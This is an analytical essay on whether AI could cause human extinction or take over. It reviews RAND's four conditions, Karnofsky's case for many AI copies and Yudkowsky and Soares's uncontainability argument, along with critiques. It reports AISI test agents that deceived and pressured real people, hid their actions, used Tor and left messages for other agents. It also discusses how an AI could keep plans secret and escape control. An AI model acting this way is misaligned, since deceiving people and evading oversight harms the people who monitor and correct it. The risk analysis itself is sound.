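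Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used a possible test. A system that is losing resilience takes longer to return to normal after a disturbance. In a simple model,

xₜ₊₁ = a × xₜ + new shock

where x is the distance from normal and a is the share of a disturbance that remains a year later. If a is 0.5, a disturbance shrinks to a tenth of its size in about three years. If a is 0.9, it takes about 22 years. New shocks then arrive before the old ones have faded, and the variance of x is about four times as large.

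Scheffer and colleagues estimated *a* from the number of trees that Pueblo people in what is now the south-western United States felled for building each year between about 500 and 1300. Their societies went through five major transformations, in which people gave up established settlements and customs. Before four of them, both *a* and the variance rose. A rise in *a* this consistent would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. Poor maize years occurred throughout without causing a collapse, so the state of the society seems to have mattered as well as the size of the shock.

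The exception was the last transformation, in the late 1200s, when the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region during a severe climate downturn. This was the most complete abandonment, but it came without the warning sign and looks more like the result of one large shock. The farmers resettled further south, so none of the five cases shows a permanent collapse of the kind Kasirzadeh fears.

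Researchers could apply the same test to AI by measuring how long countries take to recover from blackouts, cyberattacks and market crashes of similar size. If harms are accumulating, recovery should become slower and fluctuations larger before any collapse, especially where AI has spread furthest. If societies are adapting, recovery times should stay the same or shorten. A catastrophe without any earlier slowdown would be evidence for the decisive view. Advanced AI has been widely used for only a few years, so researchers will probably learn more quickly from hourly records of power grids and markets than from records of harvests or wars. A slowdown could also have other causes, such as ageing equipment, so they would need to compare countries that use AI heavily with those that don't.

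## What an AI would need to carry out such a plan

A society could weaken for decades without any AI intending it to, but killing everyone on purpose would take a plan. In a 2025 RAND study of AI and extinction, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon worked out what that plan would require.

### The hypothesis RAND tried to refute

The team tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. They expected it to hold because humans are adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that they ignored catastrophes that left survivors and asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

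They chose nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, which people commonly regard as existential threats. For each, they examined what an AI would have to do and whether anyone would survive. According to The Sociable, they considered three ways an AI could become involved in nuclear war: a government might deliberately include AI in its decision process, an AI might deceive the people who decide, or an AI might take control without permission.

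RAND found no way for nuclear war to cause human extinction, but potent greenhouse gases could in principle make the planet uninhabitable. RAND thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that was almost 100% lethal, but even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. An AI would also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves, and RAND could neither show that this was likely nor rule it out.

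The hypothesis therefore survived, but not comfortably. RAND called the gas scenario a "potential falsification", yet it couldn't say what AI would contribute. Three cases also can't prove that no scenario exists. The more useful result is a list of four things an AI would need:

- an objective to cause human extinction
- control of the physical systems that would do the killing
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
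- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

RAND concluded that the plan would fail if the AI did not meet all four of these conditions. Meeting one can make others easier to meet. An AI that is good at persuasion can get people to hand over machines, and one that controls machines depends less on people. If the four conditions were independent and the AI had a 10% chance of meeting each, the chance of meeting them all would be 1 in 10,000. If the first had a 10% chance and each of the others had a 50% chance once the earlier ones were in place, the chance of meeting them all would be 1 in 80.

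### An objective to cause extinction

The AI would need a harmful objective, which a malicious user could supply or the AI could develop itself. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but achieved nothing. A user can supply such an objective in one sentence, so the need for one provides little protection if a capable system is available to anyone willing to do that.

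There is no comparable evidence of an AI developing by itself the aim of killing everyone. The evidence is of AIs using harmful means to pursue tasks they were given. In AISI's test in July 2026, agents attacked real people and organisations while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

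RAND's condition may be too strict, because an AI could kill everyone without having that as its objective. In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, the machines that overheat the Earth serve some other purpose, and the deaths are a side effect. RAND ruled out accidents in the gas scenario because the AI would have to hide its work for years from people who would otherwise stop it, which it could not do by accident. That reasoning is convincing while people can still stop the AI. An AI that had already taken control would have no reason to hide, and it could cause extinction without intending to.

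### Control of the physical systems

The AI would also need to operate whatever does the damage, such as nuclear launch systems or chemical factories, to use RAND's examples. It might break into such systems, and AISI's tests on a simulated industrial network suggest that this is becoming feasible, at least when nobody is defending the network.

Running an industry takes much more than access to a factory's computers. In the gas scenario, somebody would also have to buy the raw materials, replace worn pumps and build new plants. A forged missile warning requires much less control, because the military already maintains the missiles and trains the crews.

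People might also hand over control willingly. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, expects companies and armies to put AI in charge of large numbers of vehicles, robots and perhaps weapons because it would be profitable or useful. An AI could gain control this way without attacking anything, and a record of good behaviour would make people more willing to give it control.

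### Persuading people and keeping a secret

The best direct evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

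The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the top performers in each of the stronger groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. Many later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

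| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

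Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. This helps explain the result, but it is still almost as worrying, because an AI recruiting helpers would not have those limits and could talk to thousands of people at once.

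Changing someone's mind about a policy is very different from recruiting an accomplice to mass murder. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, and changing their opinion or making a small donation didn't put them in danger. A factory manager would have more time to think, colleagues to consult and much more to lose. An AI would probably do better to give people harmless-looking tasks without telling them the purpose.

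This matters for secrecy too. If each person who understands the plan has a yearly chance *p* of revealing it, the chance that *N* people keep the secret for *T* years is roughly

e^(−p × N × T)

Suppose *p* is 1 in 1,000. With 200 people who know the plan, the chance of keeping it secret for 20 years is about 2%. With five, it is about 90%. People who run a conspiracy usually have to tell its members something, whereas an AI could do the planning itself and keep *N* close to zero. But workers can report what they see without understanding it, and instruments can detect a gas leak.

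AISI's test is a small real example of both persuasion and concealment. The agent researched the people who ran a software project, then used invented identities to press a maintainer, who refused its code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under another name. One agent left public messages with instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and some later agents found and used them.

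The agent had tried to disguise its traffic with Tor, an anonymity network, but the Tor traffic alerted AISI's security team, which stopped the test within about an hour. By then, up to three days had passed since the behaviour began. AISI had no monitoring designed for this, so three days is a poor guide to how long an agent could stay hidden from people who were looking for it. Three days is also far shorter than the years that most of these plans would take. AISI warned that in several cases only human vigilance, not a technical barrier, had stopped the agent.

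### Surviving without people

An AI runs on computers, which need electricity, cooling and repairs. A plan that destroys the power grid or kills the people who run it also threatens the AI. According to The Sociable, RAND wrote that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The AI would then have to find and kill the survivors, perhaps for years, without the industry that had supported it.

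Electricity would be the immediate problem, because data centres commonly keep only enough diesel to run for one to three days. The chips would last longer. In a 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models, Meta reported about 220 faults in chips or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips. Even if every fault had been permanent, the failure rate would be about 9% a year, and roughly 40% of the chips would still work after ten years.

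A small AI system could keep running for a long time. A server with eight advanced chips uses about 10 kilowatts. A 400-watt solar panel produces perhaps 70 watts on average, so around 140 panels and a large set of batteries could power the server. But it would have trouble acting against people in a village on another continent, and it could not replace its own chips. The most advanced chips come from factories whose printing machines each contain more than 100,000 parts, made by thousands of suppliers.

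Many people therefore conclude that an AI would need a robot workforce to replace humans before getting rid of them. On that view, starting a nuclear war early would be self-defeating, because it would destroy the factories that make robots and chips. The AI would have to wait while people built a largely automated economy, or build one in secret. A robot industry big enough to replace human labour would be hard to hide, so people would have a chance to attack it while it still depended on them.

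Others argue that a few surviving robots might be enough. They would still have the world's cars, motors, solar panels and computers, and could build more robots from salvaged parts. They also wouldn't need to copy modern industry, which people designed to make things cheaply in huge quantities. A slower, simpler way of making chips might be unprofitable for a company but good enough for an AI with no competitors.

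Whether this would work depends on how quickly robots can replace themselves. If each robot makes *b* new ones a year and lasts *L* years, their number grows only if

b × L > 1

Suppose 1,000 robots can build 100 a year (*b* = 0.1) and each lasts five years (*L* = 5). Then *b* × *L* is 0.5, and the robots die out. If they can build 300 a year, *b* × *L* is 1.5, and they multiply. Sceptics think improvised robots would be less precise than the ones that made them, so *b* and *L* would both fall with each generation. Salvage could keep *b* high for a while, but eventually the robots would need new chips. With only one or two robots, an accident could end the project.

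Today's robots are probably far from being able to maintain themselves. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, but most of them stay in one place and repeat a narrow task while people supply the parts and fix the breakdowns. A better measure of self-maintenance than the number of robots would be how much of a robot factory, including its suppliers and repairs, could run for a year without anyone entering it.

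An AI could manage without robots in two ways. It could keep people alive to do the work, by paying, deceiving or threatening them, but this would postpone extinction. Or it might not care about its own survival. An AI that a person had told to destroy humanity, for example, could accept its own shutdown. It would still have to kill the survivors before its power ran out, or leave behind something that would.

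RAND also pointed out that a shrunken population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. If so, humanity could die out long after the AI had stopped working. This seems to conflict with RAND's claim that all four conditions are necessary, though an AI that depended on a later catastrophe would be relying on luck.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns for awareness of these risks, criticised the study a month after it appeared. Its main objections were that RAND had no good reason to assume that a superintelligence would keep to three familiar methods, and that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to take power. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's population of nine million. An AI that gained control of the world in a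 similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace.

The Observatory added that an AI might not need much force, because it could shape what people believe through the media, or steal money and hire people to do what it couldn't do itself. It also thought Vermeer's article was more reassuring than the study, which treated two of the three nuclear routes as serious risks but rejected them as extinction threats mainly because people would survive a nuclear winter.

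Defenders of the study replied that the Observatory had changed the question. RAND had deliberately looked at ways of killing everyone, and had not claimed that a nuclear war or a takeover would be acceptable. The defenders also asked the critics to describe a specific strategy that would work. The critics answered that control makes killing easier, because a ruler can order some of its subjects to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides.

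The objection weakens two of RAND's conditions, because an AI in secure control has less to hide and can wait while people build the robots that will replace them. But the difficulty then lies in gaining that control. Rotterdam is a weak comparison because the German army was already in the country and could enforce the surrender. An AI would need a similar means of enforcement in many countries, several of which have nuclear weapons and might use force if they saw a neighbour losing control.

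### Hundreds of millions of human-level workers

Taking control may not require superintelligence. Karnofsky argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Training an advanced AI takes far more computing than running one copy, so a company that had just finished training could use the same computers to run a great many copies. The number that could run for a time *t* is

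N = C ÷ (r × t)

where *C* is the computing used in training and *r* is the computing one copy uses per second. For example, if training took 10³¹ operations and a copy needed 10¹⁵ a second, the computers could run about 300 million copies for a year:

10³¹ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3 × 10⁸

Karnofsky reached a similar figure of several hundred million copies for a human-level system built around 2036. That would be more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money, pay for more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

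Karnofsky thinks the AIs would behave well until they had somewhere safe to operate, because people could otherwise switch off their servers. They might persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. He compares this to a revolution, in which most opponents of a government avoid hopeless attacks and wait until they can act together. Having many rival companies with their own AIs would offer little protection if the AIs sided with one another.

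The number of copies depends heavily on *r*. Systems that work through a problem at length before answering use much more computing, and if a copy needed 100 times as much, the 300 million would become three million, which is still a very large organisation. The assumption that the copies would cooperate against people is harder to judge. Agents in the Hugging Face attack and in AISI's test shared information without permission, but they were working on the same assigned task, which is a much weaker form of cooperation than a common plan to overthrow humanity.

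More workers would make it easier to control physical systems and persuade people, but they would not solve the problem of survival, because hundreds of millions of copies in a few data centres would depend on the same power lines and repair crews. Karnofsky also sets aside why the AIs would attack. His conclusion concerns defeat, which could mean that people are killed, enslaved or contained, so it doesn't meet RAND's standard of extinction.

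### Accidents and smaller catastrophes

Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that none of RAND's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. That finding doesn't apply to catastrophes that leave survivors, and most of those catastrophes require fewer of the four conditions.

| Event | Harmful objective | Physical control | Persuasion or secrecy | Survival without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
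| Deliberate extinction, according to RAND | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Nuclear war from a forged warning | Some goal that war would serve | Access to warning data | Needed until launch | Not needed |
| Nuclear war from a software fault | Not needed | A place in the warning system | Not needed | Not needed |
| Grid failure lasting months | Not always needed | Control of grid equipment | Needed to avoid removal | Only if repairs must keep failing |

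A software fault in a warning centre can mislead officers without any persuasion, because they already expect the system to inform them. AI's dependence on the people who keep it running is perhaps the strongest obstacle to deliberate human extinction today, but it gives little protection against a war or a blackout that kills millions, because neither would have to kill those people.

RAND examined one such case in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote. The report describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the American president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response. The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, but it presents the attack as an emergency without addressing whether the agents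 could kill everyone.

Vermeer advised reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. Smaller arsenals would limit the damage from both faulty and forged warnings. He rejected stopping AI development, arguing that people value its benefits too much to give them up for a highly uncertain risk of extinction. He weighed those benefits only against extinction, so his argument leaves open how much risk of a smaller catastrophe would be acceptable.

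## The argument from strategies humans cannot foresee

The defenders of RAND's study asked its critics to describe a specific strategy that would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, think nobody can do this or needs to. They argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity by means people could not foresee, much as a chess master beats a novice.

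### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A novice who plays a chess master can be nearly certain of losing but has little idea which moves the master will make. Even if the novice could narrow each move down to ten equally likely options, the chance of correctly predicting 40 in a row would be 1 in 10⁴⁰.

The moves are hard to predict because the opponent is more skilled. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well by making the same moves. When you reason about such an opponent, you become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome, which is called *Vingean uncertainty*. The term is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. When he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, his editor told him that no one could write that story.

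This kind of unpredictability is different from randomness. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5% chance. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your percentages. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A strange move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason you missed, while the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your forecasts of single moves don't contain everything you believe about the game, because you can't work out all the positions that could follow each move.

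The forecast also depends on knowing the program's goal. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win.

### Rich domains and the air conditioner

Greater intelligence doesn't help in every game. Tic-tac-toe has only nine squares, and most people can learn to play it perfectly. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against someone who plays that way.

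A domain is *rich* relative to human intelligence if it is too large and irregular for people to search all the best strategies, and if what they know of its rules doesn't let them easily prove what is impossible. Richness is a matter of degree. Nobody can search all of chess, but its rules still let people prove that some things are impossible. For example, a player with only a king and a bishop can never checkmate a lone king, however clever the player is.

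Almost every real-world situation offers more possible actions than chess. Even a real game of tic-tac-toe does, because it takes place in a room with people and machines. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on Arbital, a reference website about AI alignment, describes a hypothetical program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander 20,000 dollars to punch its opponent.

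The radio example has a real precedent. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, at the University of Sussex, set out to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, using a program that imitated evolution. One of the circuits worked by picking up radio waves from a nearby computer. The program did not understand radio, and it was certainly not more intelligent than its designers. Arbital notes that an AI can be unpredictable because it searches where people have trouble looking, even if it is less capable than they are overall. A surprising strategy is therefore not enough to show that an AI has become superintelligent.

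*Strong uncontainability* means that an agent has strategies an observer would not expect to work even if told of them, because they depend on facts the observer doesn't know. In chess, by contrast, a master can usually explain a winning move to a novice afterwards, because the novice knows the same rules.

Yudkowsky's example is an air conditioner. If you asked someone from the tenth century how people in the twentieth might cool a house, they could suggest building it somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. An air conditioner heats a gas by compressing it, releases the heat outdoors, and then cools the gas by letting it expand. Even with the exact blueprint, the person would not expect the machine to cool anything until somebody explained it or switched it on, because they would know nothing about how pressure affects temperature or how electricity drives a motor.

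An indirect route to catastrophe might depend on an instability that no scientist has noticed. An inspector could then read every order the AI had placed and every message it had sent without seeing anything dangerous.

Strong uncontainability depends on the domain as well as the agent. A superintelligence might have many such strategies for influencing people but none for playing tic-tac-toe, at least if it could affect only the board.

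### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes "hard calls", which are predictions about a path that small changes along the way could alter, from "easy calls", which are predictions about where a system will end up whichever path it takes. Adler's review of the book repeats the example of an ice cube in a cup of water, which will melt even though nobody can predict how each molecule will move.

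The book therefore makes no claim about when somebody will build a superintelligence, what technology it will use or which steps it will take to kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares think these details are hard to predict but the outcome is easy to predict. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare the situation to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human.

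Three chapters of the book tell a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and invents microscopic factories that can reproduce. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as an illustration, not a prediction. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) points out many places where better security might have stopped Sable. That is a fair criticism of the story, but it doesn't refute the claim that some other plan would succeed. By the same reasoning, the story isn't evidence that such a plan exists.

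Unforeseen strategies are only part of the book's case. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an AI to think faster than people, remember more and copy itself. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they believe such advantages would let even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" win. Karnofsky makes a similar argument about hundreds of millions of human-level workers.

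### The argument as premises

The part of the case that relies on unforeseen strategies needs at least five premises:

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human survival.
2. The superintelligence is far better than people at finding ways to reach its goals in the real world.
3. The real world is a rich domain, so it contains strategies that people haven't thought of and might not recognise.
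4. At least one strategy available to the superintelligence would defeat humanity, even if people resisted.
5. The superintelligence would find such a strategy and carry it out.

If all five are true, humanity would lose, although nobody could say in advance how. That would be an extremely important thing to know.

The fact that the world allows many strategies doesn't mean that one of them would win. A chess player with only a king and a bishop against a lone king has plenty of moves that a novice wouldn't expect, but none of them leads to checkmate. Someone who accepts that a superintelligence would surprise people still needs a reason to think that one of its surprises would be enough to win.

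Even if the premises hold, they don't indicate when a catastrophe would happen, because they describe what would follow after somebody built a superintelligence. They also don't specify how it would happen, so a government can't use them to choose between protecting power grids and improving missile-warning systems. They mainly support measures that would work against any strategy, such as the treaty against developing superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

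Nor do the premises give a probability, which has to come from how confident someone is in each of them. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told a *New York Times* columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Suppose someone is 90% sure of each premise, given that the earlier ones are true:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The conclusion would then be about 59% likely. For these five premises alone to make it 99.5% likely, each would need a probability of about 99.9%.

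### What this means for a list of routes

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligence's victory would be just as certain even if researchers proved that an AI could not kill everyone with volcanoes, greenhouse gases, nuclear weapons or blackouts, because it would have other strategies. For the same reason, RAND's three cases can't settle whether an AI could kill everyone.

Some obstacles, however, apply to any strategy, such as the AI's need for electricity and working chips. The tenth-century observer could not have explained the air conditioner but could have stopped it by cutting the cable. Evidence that an AI could not survive without human workers is therefore more relevant to unknown strategies than evidence that Yellowstone contains too little eruptible magma.

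Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that an unforeseen strategy might remove the general obstacles too. Sable's tiny factories, for example, would replace human industry. But the unknown strategy would then have to provide a supply of energy and a means of making spare parts, as well as a way to kill everyone, all before people could interfere.

Examining particular routes also provides some indirect evidence. If many promising routes failed by wide margins, it would be reasonable to be slightly less confident that an unexamined one would succeed. This evidence is limited because researchers can examine only the routes that people think of, which may be a poor sample of those a superintelligence would find.

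### How far the world resembles chess

Part of the reason people can be so confident about chess is that they can measure who is stronger. The Elo rating system uses past results to give each player a rating, and then predicts the stronger player's average score:

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the difference between the two ratings. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If D is 800, E is about 0.99. The prediction works because both players have played many games. Nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity, so there is no rating to put into the formula. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a broader pattern instead. Intelligence made humans the dominant species, so they expect something more intelligent to take our place.

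Chess also has an exact definition of winning, and one player's gain is the other's loss. But conflicts between countries often end in compromise or stalemate, or leave both sides worse off. An AI might get most of what it wanted while many people survived, so we couldn't tell from a prediction that it would "win" which of these outcomes to expect.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee adds other differences between chess and real-world contests in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Both chess players can see the whole board, while nobody in a war or an election has all the information. The rules of chess are also simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. Outside chess, even very clever people often have to run experiments to find out what works, and these take time and resources that extra intelligence can't always replace.

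Lee also finds a tension in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the results of evolution, such as the peacock's tail, are impossible to predict in detail however clever you are. Yet their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Lee argues that if living things are too complicated to predict, even a superintelligence would have to learn about them by slow trial and error.

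One reader of Understanding AI replied that an AI could wipe out humanity even if its predictions were far from perfect. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. These replies count against the idea that chaos would make a superintelligence helpless, but they don't show that a robust plan for killing everyone exists.

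In Kraus's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about experiments by arguing that a superintelligence would run detailed simulations, extract more information from existing data, design technology with wide safety margins and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus agrees that this could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that it would make microscopic factories easy to invent, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman.

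Having many people would also help more in a conflict with an AI than it does in chess. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests that AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, would beat all the world's grandmasters working together, even if they had a day to choose each move. But a chess team can make only one move at a time, while billions of people can act at once in different places. People also start with nearly all the money, weapons and land, a large advantage similar to the extra pieces a weaker chess player can be given to offset a gap in skill.

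Humans could also use AI themselves. Lee points out that anyone can get roughly even odds against a chess program by running another copy of it and playing the moves it suggests. He thinks the relevant contest would be between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to control the second AI either, and that the AIs might cooperate against humans. Kraus answers that imperfect control may be enough to prevent widespread collusion. The strength of the chess comparison therefore depends partly on how well developers can control AIs weaker than a superintelligence.

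### What past surprises show

Yudkowsky argues from history for strong uncontainability. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen the technology of the twentieth, even though both groups had the same kind of brain. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to know all the important facts about the universe. The argument is convincing support for the limited conclusion that scientists will almost certainly discover things nobody now expects, and that a superintelligence might discover them sooner.

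However, the example is better evidence for the power of knowledge than for the power of intelligence. People in the twentieth century could build air conditioners because many earlier generations had made instruments, run experiments and recorded the results. Humans lived for hundreds of thousands of years without anything comparable. The induction supports Yudkowsky's conclusion only if a superintelligence could make centuries' worth of discoveries quickly, which Lee doubts.

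The Spanish conquest of Mexico is a closer historical parallel because the two societies fought. According to *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, the Aztecs did not appreciate the power of cannons and boats until they saw them in action, even though they had gathered excellent intelligence about Hernán Cortés from the time he arrived. They also didn't know about night-fighting tactics.

But the Aztecs could understand most of what defeated them. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, one speaker describes Spanish armour as similar to Aztec armour but better. Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, and the Aztecs understood alliances well. Smallpox killed a large part of the population. The conquest is good evidence that a small force can win with moderate advantages and other people's help, but weaker evidence that it needs strategies its enemies can't recognise.

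People have also foreseen some weapons without knowing how to make them. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs dropped from aircraft in a 1914 novel, about three decades before the United States used them. Scientists had already discovered radioactivity, so he had the general idea, though he was wrong about how the bombs would work. A future strategy would therefore look stranger to us the more undiscovered facts it requires.

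### Limits that Yudkowsky accepts

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that a superintelligence could do anything. He lists two kinds of argument against strong uncontainability.

People understand some domains well enough to rule out certain strategies. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms but don't change their nuclei, and an atom's nucleus determines whether it is lead or gold. We can therefore be confident that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. A medieval alchemist would have thought this possible, so scientific progress can rule out old strategies as well as reveal new ones.

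The other is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of alien civilisations although the universe seems to have had ample time to produce them. If some undiscovered law allowed travel faster than light, aliens could have reached us from much further away, and their absence would be even harder to explain. This is weak evidence that no such law exists, and so it puts a loose limit on what the most advanced agents can do.

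Yudkowsky also leaves open how well people could contain an AI running on an isolated computer with very limited ways to communicate. He asks whether the highest reasonable confidence in containing it under the best conditions would be closer to 20% or 80%.

His criterion of how well people understand a domain can help sort indirect routes by how open they are to unforeseen strategies. People know how much heat it takes to melt a given volume of rock, so an unforeseen strategy is unlikely to make Yellowstone's crystal mush erupt with little energy. They understand much less about what would persuade a president that an attack was real, or what flaws remain in a power company's software. Unforeseen strategies are therefore a more serious concern for nuclear war and infrastructure than for volcanoes.

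### Whether anyone can test it

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) complain that there is little evidence in the book for the claim in the book's title. As their essay's title suggests, they also think nothing could prove the claim wrong. They run the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the debate. If nobody can say how the AI would win, showing that a particular plan would fail doesn't count against the prediction. Years without a catastrophe don't count against it either if superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

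One reader replied that it is a mistake to accept only empirical evidence, since arguments from general principles can also be sound. Defenders of the book can add that the opposite claim, that people would keep control of a superintelligence, is just as hard to test beforehand. Both points are right, but they don't justify great confidence in either claim, because neither can be checked before the event.

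Researchers could test parts of the argument now. They could ask an AI for plans in a safe setting such as a simulated computer network, have experts judge which would work, and then run them all. If plans that experts dismissed often succeeded, and did so more often with stronger models, that would support the claim about unforeseen strategies. In an example from the board game Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 that commentators at first took for a mistake, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. But everyone knew the rules of Go, so the move shows ordinary unpredictability, not a strategy based on unknown facts. Tests in biology or politics would tell us more, though they would be much harder to run safely.

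### Who has to prove what

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence and that the book offers thought experiments instead. Nobody can fairly ask critics to prove that no unknown strategy exists, because nobody can check every possibility in a complex domain. If being unable to rule out such a strategy counted as evidence for disaster, people could use the same reasoning to predict almost anything.

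Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, puts the burden of proof on anyone who says there is a limit to how much intelligence can achieve. He isn't certain that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, but he thinks even a 1 or 2% chance of everyone dying would be far too high to tolerate.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone who says that disaster is nearly certain has to justify that confidence, while someone who wants to build a dangerous machine has to show that it is safe, as the owner of a new nuclear reactor does. Reason's objection is strong against the book's certainty but much weaker as a defence of building superintelligence. For an engineer, the idea of a rich domain is a sensible warning not to rely on having thought of every way a system could escape.

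A demand for safety still needs some limit, since any new technology might have unknown dangers. In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing collisions of equal or greater energy for billions of years without harm. That record was evidence against dangers nobody had imagined as well as the ones people feared. Superintelligence has no similar record, but this alone doesn't justify Adler's figure of 1 or 2%, which would have to come from evidence about the AI's likely goals and abilities.

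### Whether intelligence brings power

Another objection is that the argument assumes the power it should establish. The problem is easiest to see in the debate over whether people would have chances to stop a superintelligence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, give it access to weapons and lose the ability to shut it down.
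2. At each checkpoint, people would have an opportunity to intervene.
3. People can therefore prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues think that most of these checkpoints would fail once a superintelligence existed. They follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. They take these domains to include planning and persuasion, so they expect a superintelligence to make money in financial markets, hack into military networks and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off.

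Their reply depends heavily on how "superintelligence" is defined. If it means something that can get whatever it needs despite resistance, then by definition nobody could stop it, but the question becomes whether such a thing can exist. If it means only something that thinks much better than people do, then the claim that it could gain resources and avoid shutdown needs separate evidence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) describes conflating the two himself. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains, and a questioner pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world.

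Swoboda and colleagues can support their argument with evidence as well as the definition. Experiments show that AI can persuade people better than skilled humans can, and agents have broken into real organisations during tests. These results show that some kinds of thinking bring some power, but they are far from showing that better thinking would overcome every obstacle at once.

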